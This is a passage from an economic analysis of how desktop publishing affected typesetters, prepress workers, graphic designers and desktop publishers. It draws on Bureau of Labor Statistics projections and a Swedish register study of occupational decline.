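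The Bureau's middle projection for 2000, including lithographic and photoengraving workers, was 201,000. The household survey found 57,000 full-time prepress employees that year, but it tends to give lower numbers than the employer survey. In 2005 it found 42,000, while employers reported 72,050. Scaling up the 2000 figure by the same proportion gives a rough estimate of just under 100,000, about half the projection. No plausible adjustment would bring the estimate near 201,000.

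Twenty years later, the Bureau reported in its prepress profile, based on 2006 employment, that desktop publishing had moved the work to advertising agencies, design firms and large corporations, and that customers now sent in pages they had already laid out. It projected that prepress employment would fall 21 percent by 2016, from 71,000 to 56,000, and that employment of job printers would fall 9 percent.

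That was also much too optimistic. The employer count had already fallen to 43,430 by May 2011, halfway through the period, although the new definition may account for part of the drop. In the household survey, the three-year average fell by two thirds, from 42,000 in 2005–2007 to 14,000 in 2015–2017. This time the Bureau's main mistake was to expect demand for printed material to keep growing with incomes, school enrollments and education levels.

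In terms of the model introduced earlier, the 1987 projection failed because work moved to another occupation, and the later one failed largely because market size, k, fell. A forecast that gets only one of these changes right can still fail.

In its newest figures, in *Fastest declining occupations*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 15.3 percent drop in prepress employment, from 24,700 in 2025 to 20,900 in 2035. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) cautions that its projections are scenarios, not forecasts, and advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of a change than to exact numbers. By that standard, the 2006 projection was reasonably good on direction but poor on size, and the 1987 projection got even the direction wrong for typesetting as a whole.

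Both projections overestimated the number of jobs. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that 20,900 is more likely to be too high than too low. The recent leveling-off suggests the opposite. The remaining workers may be doing work that is harder to hand over to customers.

### Software or the decline of print

Printing has shrunk a great deal since 2000, so desktop publishing cannot be responsible for every lost prepress job. Press operators are a useful comparison because they depend on the same demand for printed matter, but page layout software does not do their work. If falling demand had been the only cause, employment in both groups should have declined at similar rates.

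There were 222,000 press operators in 1986. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 199,000 printing machine operators in 2002 and 144,260 press operators in 2025.

| Period for prepress | Change in prepress | Comparison group | Change in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 2005 | Down 58% | Press operators, 1986 to 2002 | Down 10% |
| 2005 to 2025 | Down 67% | Press operators, 2002 to 2025 | Down 28% |
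| 2011 to 2025 | Down 45% | Printing industry, May 2011 to October 2026 | Down 30% |

If prepress employment had fallen only as fast as press operator employment in the first period, it would have dropped by about 18,000 jobs instead of about 101,000. The timing also rules out the internet as the main cause of the early losses. According to a column in the trade magazine Printing Impressions, print volume most recently peaked in mid-2000, when the industry employed 809,000 people. Typesetters were therefore losing work during the first fifteen years of desktop publishing while the industry still had plenty of printing to do.

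The software may even have helped press operators. According to the CreativePro column, the old routine of sketches, paste-ups and proofs had discouraged people from ordering print, and desktop publishing removed that obstacle. Cheaper page preparation could therefore increase printing without creating more work for typesetters, a possibility Barnett had already raised about newspapers in the Linotype years.

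The causes of job losses after 2000 are harder to separate. The Printing Impressions column, written when printing employment had fallen to 640,200, describes the move of jobs from print production to creative firms as desktop publishing "still rippling through the industry" and says the internet did not cause that move. But it attributes the loss of 168,800 printing jobs since 2000 mainly to lower print volume, because employment and shipments had fallen at about the same rate.

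Productivity figures for 2003 to 2006 fit the first argument better. Printing output rose by 3.5 percent over that period while hours worked fell by 5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Printing and Related Support Activities*.

The 2020s look different. An updated version of that page from the Bureau of Labor Statistics shows output falling every year from 2022 to 2025, by about 15 percent in all, while hours worked fell by only about 8 percent. Output per hour went down, so the industry as a whole lost jobs because printers had less to print, not because machines got better.

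The years from 2011 give the cleanest comparison because the employer counts defined prepress the same way throughout. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2011 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put printing employment at 478,970, and by October 2026 it was 335,800. Prepress lost about 19,600 jobs by 2025. It would have lost about 13,000 if it had declined at the industry's rate, so the industry's decline could account for up to two thirds of the loss.

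That is an upper limit, because the industry lost some jobs to pressroom automation and prepress software. Demand also fell for reasons other than the internet. *Printing*, an older industry profile from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, listed computerization and imports alongside the internet as reasons to expect fewer jobs.

Desktop publishing and related software appear to have caused most of the job losses up to the mid-2000s, and the decline of print appears to have caused a large share, possibly most, of those after 2011. The causes are least clear from 2005 to 2011, when prepress lost 40 percent of its jobs, because those years included a severe recession and the change of definition.

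### How long the decline took

Typesetting had ceased to be a separate trade by about twenty years after 1985. Anyone who feared this in 1985 predicted it more accurately than the government did in its projections. In its profile based on 2006 employment, the Bureau judged that desktop publishing had eliminated most of the typesetting and composition jobs tied to older technology.

Prepress as a whole has declined for forty years and still employs more than 20,000 people, but few of them do what a compositor did. Prepress workers now check customers' files for missing pieces, adjust pages to the paper size, produce proofs and make plates. Employers in 2006 preferred applicants with formal training in digital imaging, so experience in paste-up did not guarantee a worker one of the remaining jobs.

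Prepress workers' pay advantage has also nearly disappeared. In May 2006 the median prepress worker earned $16.01 an hour, over 20 percent more than the median for all production workers. In May 2025 the prepress median was $23.41, less than 4 percent above the production median of $22.59. The occupation's duties changed over that period, so these figures do not show that any particular worker's relative pay fell by that much.

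Bessen recalls that many typesetters learned computer skills and became desktop publishers, but gives no figures. Prepress employment fell by 58 percent from 1986 to 2005. If careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5 percent of the original workforce retires each year, or 47.5 percent over those nineteen years. Retirement could therefore have absorbed about four fifths of the decline, but only if employers hired nobody new. Each recruit with newer training meant that one more of the 1986 workers left before retirement age.

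## What happened to the workers whose occupations declined

The number of typesetters fell steeply after 1985. To learn what happened to the people who held those jobs, researchers need records that follow the same people for decades, such as Swedish government registers.

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used those registers in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* to measure how much people lost when demand for their occupation fell. Their VoxEU summary, *The individual consequences of occupational decline*, lists typesetters among the declining occupations.

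### How the study worked

The researchers identified declining occupations by comparing the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the Occupational Outlook Handbook, in which the BLS describes hundreds of occupations and reports how many people work in each. They counted an occupation as declining if its American employment fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016. They then matched the American occupations to the roughly 1,400 categories in the 1985 Swedish census. About 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in an occupation that later declined.

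They used American job counts because Sweden's detailed categories were not available after 1990. The later Swedish data had 172 broader categories, which were more likely to combine a shrinking occupation with a growing one. The handbooks list typists, whose numbers fell sharply, separately from secretaries, whose numbers grew. The Swedish figures still showed the same pattern, with employment in the declining occupations falling roughly 20 to 33 percent by 2013 relative to comparable occupations. The broad categories probably hide part of the fall.

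The main sample is 877,324 people who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They were old enough then to have settled on an occupation, and still under 65 in 2013, when the data end. For each person, the researchers added up years of employment and inflation-adjusted pre-tax earnings from 1986 to 2013.

In 1985, people in declining occupations were already more often men, had less schooling and were much more likely to work in manufacturing than other workers. The basic comparison therefore adjusts for gender, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. Military test scores provided a check on whether these adjustments were enough. Men in declining occupations had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on cognitive tests, but the gap almost disappeared after the adjustments.

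A stricter comparison also accounts for how earnings normally develop in each occupation, the growth the BLS had forecast, earlier employment trends in Sweden, and workers' broad occupational group and industry. The estimated losses are smaller, partly because this comparison removes more of the differences between workers. But it also compares occupations whose employment growth differed less, so some of the reduction reflects a milder decline.

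### How much workers lost

| Workers in declining occupations | Loss in basic comparison | Loss in stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–36 in 1985, earnings | 5% | 2% |
| Aged 25–36 in 1985, time in work | 6 months | 2 months |
| Lowest-paid third of that group, earnings | 11% | 8% |
| Lowest-paid third of that group, time in work | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Aged 37–48 in 1985, earnings | 6% | 1.5% |
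| Aged 37–48 in 1985, time in work | 8 months | 4 months |

Workers in the main group lost an average of one to two years' starting pay over 28 years. The losses built up gradually and were worst during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. The estimates are less exact than the range of 2 to 5 percent suggests, since the standard error on the 5 percent figure implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 8 percent.

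Losses stayed small even though many people left their occupations. Only 29 percent of the whole sample worked in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, so leaving was common in any case. Starting in a declining occupation lowered the chance of still working in it by 11 percentage points in the basic comparison and by 4.5 points in the stricter one. Edin and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent fall in an occupation's employment reduced its workers' chance of staying by 7 to 9.5 percent, but their earnings by only about 1 percent. The departures may have helped those who stayed by reducing competition for the remaining work. The researchers found no evidence that stayers did significantly worse than leavers.

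The lowest-paid third are the people who earned least within their own occupation, so they include workers in well-paid trades. They lost 8 to 11 percent, while the top third lost little or nothing.

A standard economic model predicts the opposite, that the best workers lose the most. Suppose demand for typists falls and they can become cashiers instead. The worst typists earn so little that they lose hardly anything by moving. The best typists lose more because they earn far more than most of them could as cashiers. To explain their findings, the researchers assumed that changing occupations takes longer for people who would be less productive in the new job. Many good typists can then move quickly into decent work, while bad typists face a long search for a badly paid job. The researchers chose this assumption to fit the earnings results, but the unemployment records support it.

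### Unemployment, retraining and retirement

Between 1992 and 2013, people who had started in declining occupations spent an average of 18 to 52 more days registered as unemployed than comparable workers. The lowest-paid third spent 63 more days, or 20 percent of that group's average. People who had started in declining occupations also spent an average of 5 to 11 more days in government retraining. That is a large increase relative to the typical total of 29 days, but few people can have learned a new trade in the extra time.

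Unemployment accounts for about a third of the lost working time, and retraining for a little under a tenth. Among the lowest-paid third of workers, the two together account for only 22 percent of the lost time. The registers do not show what these workers were doing the rest of the time. Some may have looked for work without receiving benefits or paid for their own training, and others may have stopped looking.

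Early retirement mattered more for people who were 37 to 48 in 1985. They retired two to four months earlier than similar workers in other occupations, which accounts for about half of their lost working time. Those aged 49 to 60 had smaller losses, probably because they retired before most of the decline happened.

### Why the averages may overstate the loss

The study compares workers in declining occupations with workers in other occupations, who may have benefited from the same technology. Suppose both groups would have earned 100 without the technology, but it lowers the first group's earnings to 98 and raises the second group's to 102. The comparison would show a gap of 4, although the first group lost only 2. Edin and colleagues therefore treat their average estimates as an upper bound on the loss.

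The argument holds only if workers in the other occupations did not lose out on average. The researchers divided Swedish workers into 30 groups by age, gender and education, and found that real earnings rose by at least 1.2 percent a year in every group. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because earnings might have risen faster without the new technology.

The assumption could fail if people leaving declining occupations crowded into similar ones and pushed down pay there. The gap between the two groups would then understate the losses. To test for this, the researchers dropped every category that contained both declining and non-declining occupations. The estimated losses rose only slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent, so crowding does not seem to have hidden much harm.

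Even if the assumption holds, the upper bound applies only to the average loss across all declining occupations, and workers in a particular occupation could have lost more.

### Comparison with mass layoffs

People who lose their jobs in mass layoffs usually do worse. Swedish studies that Edin and colleagues cite found losses of 4 to 6 percent of annual earnings five to ten years after the layoff, and American studies generally found 7 to 14 percent. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan report in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the early 1980s were still earning about 25 percent less than expected five years later. Losses were larger where local employment had dropped substantially and for people whose industries were declining.

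One reason for the difference is speed. When an occupation shrinks over decades, employers can stop hiring and let people retire, and workers can find another job before they lose the one they have. A plant closure allows none of this and can also depress the local economy. VoxEU warns that a sudden decline, which rapid progress in machine learning might cause, could therefore hurt workers more than the declines in the study did.

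The two kinds of study also average over different people. Layoff studies include only those who lost a job, while the Swedish averages include everyone in the occupation, including those who kept their jobs. A modest average loss can therefore include severe losses for a minority. If a fifth of an occupation's workers were laid off and their earnings fell by 25 percent, while the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be 5 percent.

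Bessen's research on automation in the Netherlands, using data on about five million workers from 2000 to 2016, found similarly gradual effects. Boston University School of Law reports that workers at firms that invested in automation lost an average of 11 percent of one year's earnings over five years, or about 2 percent of their earnings for the period. Unemployment, disability and welfare benefits offset only 13 percent of the loss.

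### How far the results apply to typesetters

The published Swedish averages cover many occupations, and typesetters were too few to affect them much. If typesetters made up 1 percent of the workers in declining occupations and each lost 30 percent of their earnings, they would add only 0.3 percentage points to the average loss. The 1985 census categories are probably detailed enough for a researcher with access to the registers to estimate typesetters' losses separately.

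Two of the study's additional tests come closer to the typesetters' situation. When the researchers counted only occupations that had shrunk by more than half, workers were much more likely to have left, but their earnings loss was no larger, at about 1 to 4 percent. When the researchers looked at occupations in which, as far as they knew, a technology had replaced all or nearly all of the tasks, workers lost about 5 to 7 percent. An average loss of that size is plausible for Swedish typesetters, though neither test can rule out a larger one.

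American typesetters had less help than Swedish workers, whose unions generally welcomed new technology and expected public programs to find work for those it displaced. There is also some evidence that Swedish retraining raised earnings. In an earlier version of the paper, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2019), Edin, Evans and colleagues tested whether the results depended on these conditions by repeating the analysis with an American survey of people who were in their twenties or just past them in 1987.

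The estimated earnings losses in the United States were close to zero, but the sample was about one-hundredth the size of the Swedish one. The researchers' preferred estimate rules out average losses of 7 percent or more, so the average American loss could have been as large as the Swedish one or zero. The survey was also too small to show whether low earners did worse, and everyone in it was young, so it can't show what happened to a compositor who was 50 when PageMaker came out. The oldest Swedes were partly protected because most occupations declined slowly, whereas desktop publishing began taking work from typesetters almost immediately.

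Research on printers themselves has addressed questions other than what they earned over their careers. *Cold Type*, Hochwald's anthropology dissertation, examines New York newspapers after computerized typesetting arrived in the mid-1970s. It describes a restructured workforce but focuses on the working culture and political organization of printers, journalists and computer service workers. Printers' outcomes also depended heavily on individual employers' terms, as the contrast between New York and Wapping showed.

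Bessen recalls that many typesetters became desktop publishers. The Swedish results make this more believable, since they show that large numbers of people can leave a shrinking occupation without losing much on average. But they do not show that typesetters moved into desktop publishing, and "many" could still mean a minority. Bessen developed desktop publishing software, so he was also more likely to meet typesetters who took it up than those who left the trade. If typesetting followed the Swedish pattern, the lowest-paid typesetters found the change hardest.

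## Graphic designers after desktop publishing

Optimists about AI often cite graphic designers, whose numbers grew while typesetting disappeared as a trade. American statistics support that growth less firmly than most people assume. For decades they counted graphic designers together with florists and window dressers, and much of that group's growth came before desktop publishing. Meanwhile, designers' median pay barely rose.

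### What designers hoped and feared

Desktop publishing software let an office manager with a Macintosh produce a newsletter without a designer. If the company printed it, even when it was bad, a designer lost the fee. Designers who kept their clients took on typesetting and page assembly, which they had previously bought from someone else.

Some prominent designers saw the extra work as an opportunity. In 1990 Rudy VanderLans, who published the Californian design magazine *Emigre*, wrote that designers could learn everything on the job, including offset printing, bookkeeping, programming and contract writing. An employer could also add all of these tasks to one person's job. Katherine McCoy, who directed a graduate design program at Cranbrook Academy of Art near Detroit, expected designers to take on roles from art and literature and to rise in the business hierarchy.

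Designers argued more fiercely about taste. In his 1993 essay "Cult of the Ugly", the design journalist Steven Heller attacked chaotic page designs, those from Cranbrook in particular. He feared that people who did not share the ideas behind the style would copy it and damage the profession. His complaint was much like the usual one about amateur layouts, but he was criticizing work done in graduate school.

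Typesetters and printers got little sympathy. A 1997 essay in *Emigre* said many printers who had gone out of business in the previous 25 years "deserved their fate".

*Emigre* and Cranbrook both adopted the Macintosh early, so these statements overrepresent enthusiasts. Designers who relied on work from local shops and restaurants had more to fear from the software and were less likely to write for a design magazine.

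### How many designers there were

Ellis and Beresford (1994) used census samples to count 596,802 designers in 1990, 76 percent more than in 1980 and 156 percent more than in 1970. Their study for the National Endowment for the Arts, *Trends in Artist Occupations*, included nearly 100 job titles in the category of designers, among them art directors, clothes designers and floral decorators.

Those percentages imply about 233,000 designers in 1970 and 339,000 in 1980, so the group grew by about 45 percent in the 1970s, before desktop publishing was available on the Macintosh.

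Growth was faster in the 1980s, but most of it seems to have come too early for desktop publishing to have caused it. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Artist Employment in 1993* (1994) gives annual figures for the same broad category from the monthly household survey. Designers' employment rose from 484,000 in 1985, the year of PageMaker's release, to 531,000 in 1990 and 541,000 in 1993, an increase of 11.8 percent in eight years. Over the same period, total employment rose 11.3 percent and employment in professional occupations rose 24 percent.

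In 1990 the census figure was about 9 percent above the household survey's count of designers who had jobs or were looking for one. Raising the survey's 1985 count of 504,000 by the same proportion gives a rough census equivalent of 548,000. By this estimate, about four fifths of the growth between 1980 and 1990 came before 1985. Sampling error could change that share considerably, but most of the growth would have come after PageMaker only if the 1985 figure were more than 17 percent too high.

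The 1990s were better for designers relative to other workers. The census occupation codes changed between 1990 and 2000, so comparisons across the decade need adjusted figures (Gaquin 2008, *Artists in the Workforce*). *Artists in the US Workforce* (2009), a blog post that reproduces that study's results, gives 619,328 designers in 1990 and 749,335 in 2000. That is a rise of 21 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the whole labor force.

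Some of these designers may have come from neighboring occupations. *Artists in the Workforce NEA study* (nerdychick2001, 2008), a blog summary of the same study, reports that the number of art directors, fine artists and animators fell from about 280,000 in 1990 to about 220,000. An illustrator who learned page layout and began calling the job design would have moved from that group to the designers, but the totals cannot show how many people did this.

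The broad category of designers kept growing after 2000. A! Magazine for the Arts gives a figure of 829,000 for 2005 to 2009, and the National Endowment for the Arts' *Working Artists in America* (2020) gives 983,000 for 2019.

Graphic designers did not share in the later part of this growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 178,530 of them on employers' payrolls in May 2005. Its handbook page *Graphic Designers*, which includes the self-employed, puts the total at 279,200 in 2010 and projects an increase of 37,300 by 2020. Instead the number fell slightly, to 270,900 in 2022, according to the national figures in O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*. That was 14 percent below the Bureau's projection for 2020. Generative AI can't be the reason, since image generators only became widely available during 2022.

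| Year | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | All designers, older codes | About 233,000 |
| 1980 | All designers, older codes | About 339,000 |
| 1990 | All designers, older codes | 596,802 |
| 1990 | All designers, newer codes | 619,328 |
| 2000 | All designers, newer codes | 749,335 |
| 2003–2005 | All designers, newer codes | 779,359 |
| 2005–2009 | All designers | 829,000 |
| 2019 | All designers | 983,000 |
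| May 2005 | Graphic designers, employees only | 178,530 |
| 2010 | Graphic designers, including self-employed | 279,200 |
| 2022 | Graphic designers, including self-employed | 270,900 |

Many designers had moved to screens, and the government now counts website and interface designers separately. There were 128,900 of them in 2024, according to Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles government figures. Adding them to the graphic designers of 2022 gives about 400,000 people, 43 percent more than the number of graphic designers in 2010. That overstates the growth, because the Bureau counted many of the people designing websites in 2010 as web developers. The two groups together probably grew, but these figures don't show by how much.

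### Pay

In slides for a 2015 talk, Bessen gives a median real wage of $19.30 an hour in 1976 and $20.07 in 2014. He does not name the occupation on the slide, but the next slides are about typesetters, print designers and web designers, so the figures are probably for designers. If so, designers' median real wage rose 4 percent in 38 years.

The employer survey shows a similar pattern for graphic designers alone. The last column gives each year's median adjusted for inflation using the consumer price index.

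| Year | Median annual pay | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $38,400 | $63,300 |
| 2010 | $43,500 | $64,200 |
| 2015 | $46,900 | $63,700 |
| 2025 | $62,960 | $63,000 |

From 2015 to 2025, real median pay fell by 1.2 percent for graphic designers and rose by 17.8 percent for web and interface designers, according to Adobe. The 2015 figure for web and interface designers is the median for the old category of web developers, so some of the rise may come from a change in who was counted.

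Bessen attributes the stagnation to the difficulty of learning new skills. In 2015, the median designer still worked mainly in print. Clients wanted websites and then mobile apps, but design schools still concentrated on print, and employers hesitated to pay for training that might be obsolete in a few years or benefit a designer's next employer. The most talented designers taught themselves and built reputations, and the top tenth earned six-figure salaries or high freelance rates. Chemjobber (2014), a blog skeptical of claims about skills gaps, quoted a similar passage by Bessen and objected that it cited no data.

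Official pay figures for graphic designers do not fit this account very well. In May 2005 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the 90th percentile of their pay at $32.53 an hour, or about $67,700 a year. In 2015 prices that is about $82,000, still well short of $100,000.

The top tenth do not seem to have pulled far ahead afterwards either. If they had, mean pay would have risen relative to the median, but the mean was 1.11 times the median in 2005 and 1.12 times in 2025. If the top tenth earn about twice the median on average, a 20 percent raise for them alone would have lifted the ratio to about 1.15.

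Chambers, in *Real Annual Wage Growth by Salary Percentile*, also finds that real pay fell for graphic designers at most pay levels between 2014 and 2024. But the details of the calculation are unreliable. It shows median real pay falling by 12 percent in 2021, which is impossible because nominal pay rose that year and inflation was 7 percent.

A more likely explanation is that the gap opened between people who design for print and people who design for screens. In 2025 the median web and interface designer earned $104,000, 65 percent more than the median graphic designer. Older census data listed some of both simply as designers, so a pay gap between two kinds of work could look like growing inequality within one occupation. Designers who moved to screens would have done well, while median pay for graphic designers stayed flat.

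Bessen's explanation has better support across the whole economy. Bessen found that pay gaps grew more within occupations that used computers more. This could account for about 45 percent of the widening pay gap between the 90th percentile and the median in the American workforce from 1990 to 2013. The cause did not seem to be a few stars taking most of the money in fields such as art and entertainment, since the gap grew no faster in a group of occupations that included those fields. In the 1980s, though, computer use was associated with a widening gap at the bottom, between the median and the lowest-paid tenth.

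The Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* rejects automation and skill shortages as explanations for sluggish wages and inequality in general. Bessen also acknowledges that the average worker's wages stagnated. Designers' flat median wage is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to design.

Changes in who worked as a designer could also have held the median down. In 1989 the median woman working full time as a designer earned $20,394 and the median man $32,549, according to Ellis and Beresford. Women designers' real earnings had risen substantially over the decade. Women's share of all arts occupations rose from 31 percent in 1970 to 44 percent in 1990. If their share of designers rose too, the overall median could have stayed flat while both men's and women's pay rose.

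### Why the number of designers grew

Demand for graphic design may have risen because cheaper pages led customers to order more of them, because designers needed more staff once they did the typesetters' work, or because the web gave designers something new to design. Boston University School of Law links the rise to desktop publishing, which would fit either of the first two explanations, but the timing fits the web better.

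In the years after 1985, designers' employment grew at about the same rate as total employment. It should have grown unusually fast if customers had responded strongly to cheaper pages. But the category also includes florists and window dressers, so the number of graphic designers may have risen sharply while the number of those other workers fell. Print volume also rose until 2000, so the software could have increased demand for pages without producing many more design jobs.

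Designers took over typesetters' tasks and are still absorbing layout work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects companies to hire fewer desktop publishers because graphic designers and others increasingly do those tasks. It is less clear how many design jobs this created. If designers' employment had only kept pace with total employment after 1985, there would have been about 539,000 designers in 1993. The survey's estimate was 541,000, a difference far smaller than the survey's margin of error.

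Design did not have to gain the jobs that prepress lost, because designers could correct a page on screen at least as quickly as they had once marked it up for a typesetter and checked the result.

The web arrived at about the right time to explain the growth of the 1990s. Employment in the broad category rose by only about 10,000 from 1990 to 1993, but the census-based count rose by 130,000 over the whole decade, so most of the increase seems to have come after 1993, as businesses began to put up websites. The broad category also kept growing after 2000, when print volume was falling. The economic boom of the late 1990s may also have contributed, and a strong housing market would have helped interior designers, who were in the same category.

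To separate the explanations, a researcher would need annual counts of graphic designers by industry, records of how they divided their time, and figures on the price and quantity of design work for print and for screens. The census samples Bessen used record industry as well as occupation, so a researcher could at least count designers in advertising and publishing separately from those in flower shops. But the employment surveys do not record how many hours designers spent setting type, and without that or similar data, nobody can tell how much of the growth came from the tasks they took over.

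On the available evidence, the web probably contributed more than desktop publishing to the growth in design jobs after the early 1990s, and neither can explain the growth of the 1970s. This makes designers a weaker precedent for the idea that automation creates enough demand to replace the work it removes, because many of the new jobs seem to have come from a separate technology that arrived about ten years later. A forecaster who expects similar job growth from AI has to assume either that demand for existing kinds of design is elastic or that another new market will appear in time.

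### Flyers, menus and price lists

Designers could have permanently lost their simplest work, as Moren claims, even as the occupation grew. Moren's comment, which Willison posted in April 2023, dates the change to about 20 to 25 years earlier, or roughly 1998 to 2003, well over a decade after PageMaker. The delay is plausible because a restaurant owner could not make a menu at home until computers and decent printers were cheap and familiar.

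Moren also says that a large fraction of designers lost their main source of income. If a third of the designers counted in 2000 had left the occupation as a result, other people would have had to replace all of them, about 250,000, within a few years, because the total in 2003–2005 was 4 percent higher than in 2000. There is no sign of mass displacement earlier, either. Designers' unemployment rate rose from 3.2 percent in 1990 to 5.4 percent in 1991, during a recession, and fell to 3.9 percent by 1993, according to the National Endowment for the Arts.

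But designers could have lost a main source of income without leaving design if they replaced menus with websites or larger print jobs. This version of the claim is much easier to believe. It would also mean that designers gave up some of their least skilled work, which by Harford's reasoning should have raised the pay of those who remained. The flat median is evidence against this version, unless the simple jobs had paid well for the time they took or typesetting added as much routine work as the menus had involved.

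Even if designers lost these jobs for good, small businesses still wanted the work done. Some owners did it themselves, and others later bought logos cheaply through design contests. If a designer who had made a living from menus and never learned to design for screens left the profession in 2001, and someone else started designing websites that year, none of these totals would change.

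## The rise and decline of the desktop publisher

Desktop publishing also created a new occupation. By 2000 about 38,000 Americans worked as desktop publishers, laying out pages on a computer, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the occupation to be one of the fastest-growing in the country. By 2025 the number of desktop publishers had fallen to 4,600.

### What desktop publishers did

A desktop publisher took text from writers and pictures from designers and turned them into finished pages. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers* (2026), the job includes adjusting the size and spacing of type, fitting pictures, making corrections and sending the final file. A phototypesetting shop had supplied only strips of type, which someone else pasted into place. A graphic designer might decide how a magazine should look, and a desktop publisher would then lay out each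 issue.

In practice the jobs overlapped. According to the Bureau's handbook entry for 2006 to 2016, also called *Desktop Publishers*, small firms gave these workers a wide range of tasks, such as creating graphics, scanning photographs, writing headlines, editing copy or converting pages for the web. Their job titles included "typographer" and "compositor", so some of them were probably typesetters who had changed tools and kept the old title. In the 1990s the Bureau classified desktop publishers as skilled printing workers, alongside compositors, but from 2000 it grouped them with office support staff, alongside typists and secretaries.

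### How far the new jobs replaced the old ones

The United States had 96,000 typesetters in 1986, counting compositors, machine operators and composing keyers. By 1996 it had about 38,000, a loss of 58,000 jobs. The new occupation of desktop publisher had about 30,000 workers that year, about half the number of typesetting jobs lost.

These numbers also limit how many typesetters could have become desktop publishers, as Bessen recalls many did. Even if every desktop publisher in 1996 had been a typesetter in 1986, they would have made up less than a third of that year's typesetters. The true share must have been lower, because many people got into the job by experimenting with the software.

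The Bureau projected that typesetting would lose about 22,000 more jobs between 1996 and 2006, and that desktop publishing would gain about as many. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt, 2010) shows that the number of desktop publishers was expected to increase from 30,446 to 52,837, but was only 31,833 in 2006.

Weakness in printing and publishing explains part of that miss. The Bureau builds its occupational projections from the expected size of each industry and the mix of workers in it. It expected six industries (commercial printing, printing services, newspapers, books, periodicals and other publishing) to lose 3 percent of their combined jobs. They lost 19 percent, which left them 16 percent below the projection. The number of desktop publishers was 40 percent below its projection, so the industries' shortfall can account for at most about two fifths of the error.

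### Thirty years of forecasts

| Period | Jobs at the start | Projected change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2006 | 30,446 | Up 74% | Up 5% |
| 2000–2010 | 38,000 | Up 67% | Down 41% |
| 2004–2014 | 34,000 | Faster growth than average | Down 57% by 2016 |
| 2006–2016 | 32,000 | Up 1% | Down 54% |
| 2010–2020 | 22,600 | Down 15% | Down 35% by 2016 |
| 2016–2026 | 14,600 | Down 14% | Down 68% by 2025 |
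| 2025–2035 | 4,600 | Down 14% | Not yet known |

Glendale Community College's *Fastest Growing Occupations, 2000-2010 time period* lists desktop publishers sixth among the occupations projected to grow fastest from 2000 to 2010. Such rankings use percentage growth, which favors small occupations. Desktop publishing was projected to gain about 25,000 jobs, compared with about 490,000 for computer support, which ranked second.

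The Bureau predicted rapid growth in its 2004–14 edition and almost none in its 2006–16 edition. It gave much the same reason both times, that the software was getting cheaper and easier to use. In the earlier edition, reprinted in Edinformatics' *Desktop Publishers*, the Bureau expected this to encourage companies to hire desktop publishers instead of sending work to outside shops. Two years later, it expected the same change to let people in other occupations do the work themselves. A forecaster could have been right about the software and still wrong about the number of jobs, because that depended on who would use the software.

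Changes in method complicate these comparisons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped counting second jobs in 2008 and unpaid family workers in 2014. But those two groups would have had to hold more than half of the 32,000 jobs to explain the drop from 2006 to 2016, and neither change affects the comparison between 2016 and 2025. The early counts are less reliable, since the Bureau's figure rose from 26,000 for 1998 to 38,000 for 2000 and it introduced a new classification in between. Because of such revisions, the Bureau left occupations out entirely when it later reviewed its projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010.

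### The forecast for 2016 to 2026

The Bureau counted 14,600 desktop publishers in 2016 and expected the occupation to lose about 2,000 jobs by 2026, according to *Job Outlook for Desktop Publishers*, a careers website's copy of the Bureau's handbook entry. By 2025 it had lost 10,000 jobs, or 68 percent, leaving 4,600. The forecast implied a decline of about 1.5 percent a year, but the actual decline averaged 12 percent.

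The Bureau of Labor Statistics has nevertheless kept forecasting slow declines. It expected a 23 percent fall from 2008 to 2018, according to Bright Hub's *Where Are the Desktop Publishing Jobs*. It lowered that to 15 percent for 2010 to 2020 and 14 percent for 2016 to 2026, and later versions of its page give 16 percent for 2018 to 2028 and 12 percent for 2020 to 2030. The occupation shrank by an average of 10 percent a year from 2010 to 2025, so each forecast from 2010 onward allowed ten years for a loss that typically took less than two.

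The current projection is 4,000 jobs in 2035, but there would be about 1,300 if the decline continued at its 2016–2025 rate. All six earlier projections in the table were too high, or on course to be, which suggests that this one is too. But they cover overlapping years in a single occupation, so their errors are not independent.

The decline may also slow. Self-employed people held about 1,000 of the jobs in 2016 and about 900 in 2025, while the number of employees fell by 73 percent. If the self-employed have a stable niche, the total could settle well above 1,300. But the household survey behind the self-employment figures is unreliable for an occupation this small.

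### Easier software, automation or less print

The Bureau blames the decline on designers, editors and others increasingly doing page layout themselves, and on organizations publishing more of their material online. Seeing where the jobs disappeared helps in judging how much each change mattered. The figures below are the Bureau's job totals multiplied by its industry percentages.

| Employer | 2006 | 2016 | Change |
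|---|---|---|---|
| Printing companies | 7,700 | 1,300 | Down 83% |
| Publishers | 11,200 | 4,500 | Down 60% |
| Everyone else, including the self-employed | 13,100 | 8,800 | Down 33% |

The number of desktop publishers in the printing industry fell by 83 percent in ten years, while the industry's total employment took 26 years, from 2000 to 2026, to fall by 58 percent. A decline in printing therefore cannot explain the loss of desktop publishing jobs at printing companies. These companies used to lay out pages for customers, who later learned to send in finished files.

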